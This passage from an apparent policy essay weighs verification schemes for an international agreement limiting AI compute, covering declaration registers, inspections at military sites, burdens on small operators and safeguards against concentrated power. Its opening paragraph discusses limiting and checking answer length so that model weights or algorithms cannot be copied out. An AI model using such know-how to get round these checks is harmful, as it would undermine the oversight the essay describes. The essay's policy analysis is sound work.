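Limiting the length of each answer would protect a large model. At one kilobyte a day, copying the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than 380,000 years. But Baker and colleagues warn that a few kilobytes could reveal a valuable algorithm, so the operator should check the content of each answer as well as its length.

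Harack and colleagues propose a similar data centre for confidential analysis, together with verification hardware in ordinary data centres. They think AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Until then, inspectors can count chips under managed access, but checking secret work will require more trust.

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors must pass on only relevant information and may not take data or storage devices from a site during a monitored training run. But the draft's technical body must share everything it receives with the United States and China. A company in Brazil or France might reasonably worry that its declaration would help American and Chinese competitors. What the technical body shares with each government should depend on what that government needs to check, and independent auditors should confirm that the body isn't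 hiding violations.

### Military sites and target lists

Armed forces and intelligence agencies are likely to object to ordinary inspections. MIRI's draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It website acknowledge that some agencies may want no monitoring and that different rules could seem unfair, especially if the process for setting them is unbalanced.

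Exempting military buildings completely would undermine the declaration, because a government could move Site A's eight extra servers into one, where inspectors couldn't check them. A better rule would limit what inspectors see there but still require a count of the chips. Governments could also keep AI chips away from their most secret facilities where possible, as Harack and colleagues recommend.

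Some secrets will remain difficult to handle. Harack and colleagues assume that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that treaties may have to cover that work. They expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to face severe political obstacles.

An enemy could use the register as a target list. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, and suggest that deterrence and physical protection would reduce the risk. Declaring the largest AI sites would also reveal little, since they are already easy to find.

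This reply is only partly convincing for MIRI's draft, because Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips kept in fewer places are easier to disable. A register would help governments stop a country that broke the agreement, but it would also help an attacker who had no such reason to act. One compromise would be to keep exact locations in encrypted files and release each location only for an approved inspection.

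### Small operators and concentrated power

A dispute that is minor for a large cloud company could be expensive for a small one. MIRI's five-day deadline applies to governments, so the operator would have less time to answer. A university with three servers may have nobody who can reconstruct old delivery records in two days. Baker and colleagues avoid much of this burden by limiting their scheme to computing on thousands of chips. They also suggest that small data owners could state that their data complied with the rules, and spot checks would confirm that the owners were small.

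MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would cover many such operators. Regulators could offer them a standard form and help with their first declaration. They could also allow more time when only a few chips are involved, because a missing university server is less urgent than a suspected cluster of 10,000 chips.

The most basic objection is that whoever controls access to computing could use that power against companies, political opponents or weaker countries. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting this risk through narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. They accept that their plan could still help authoritarian governments, but argue that superintelligence would be worse because it could give perhaps one to ten people control of the most powerful technology. This comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect, and people who doubt that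 would see much less reason to create such a large new power.

The draft could do more to spread power. The United States and China can amend the agreement without the other members' consent, and a company has no right of its own to appeal. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve enforcement when a verification tool can also disable chips. This would limit abuse, but it would also let a violator's allies block action.

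It would make sense to require more agreement for more harmful measures. A single government could send a query, and an inspection could go ahead unless a large majority objected. Suspending a whole site would need support from several governments other than the accuser and the accused, and the operator could appeal to an independent panel. A suspension could expire after 30 days unless those governments renewed it, so that nobody could keep a rival's computers off by refusing to close an investigation.
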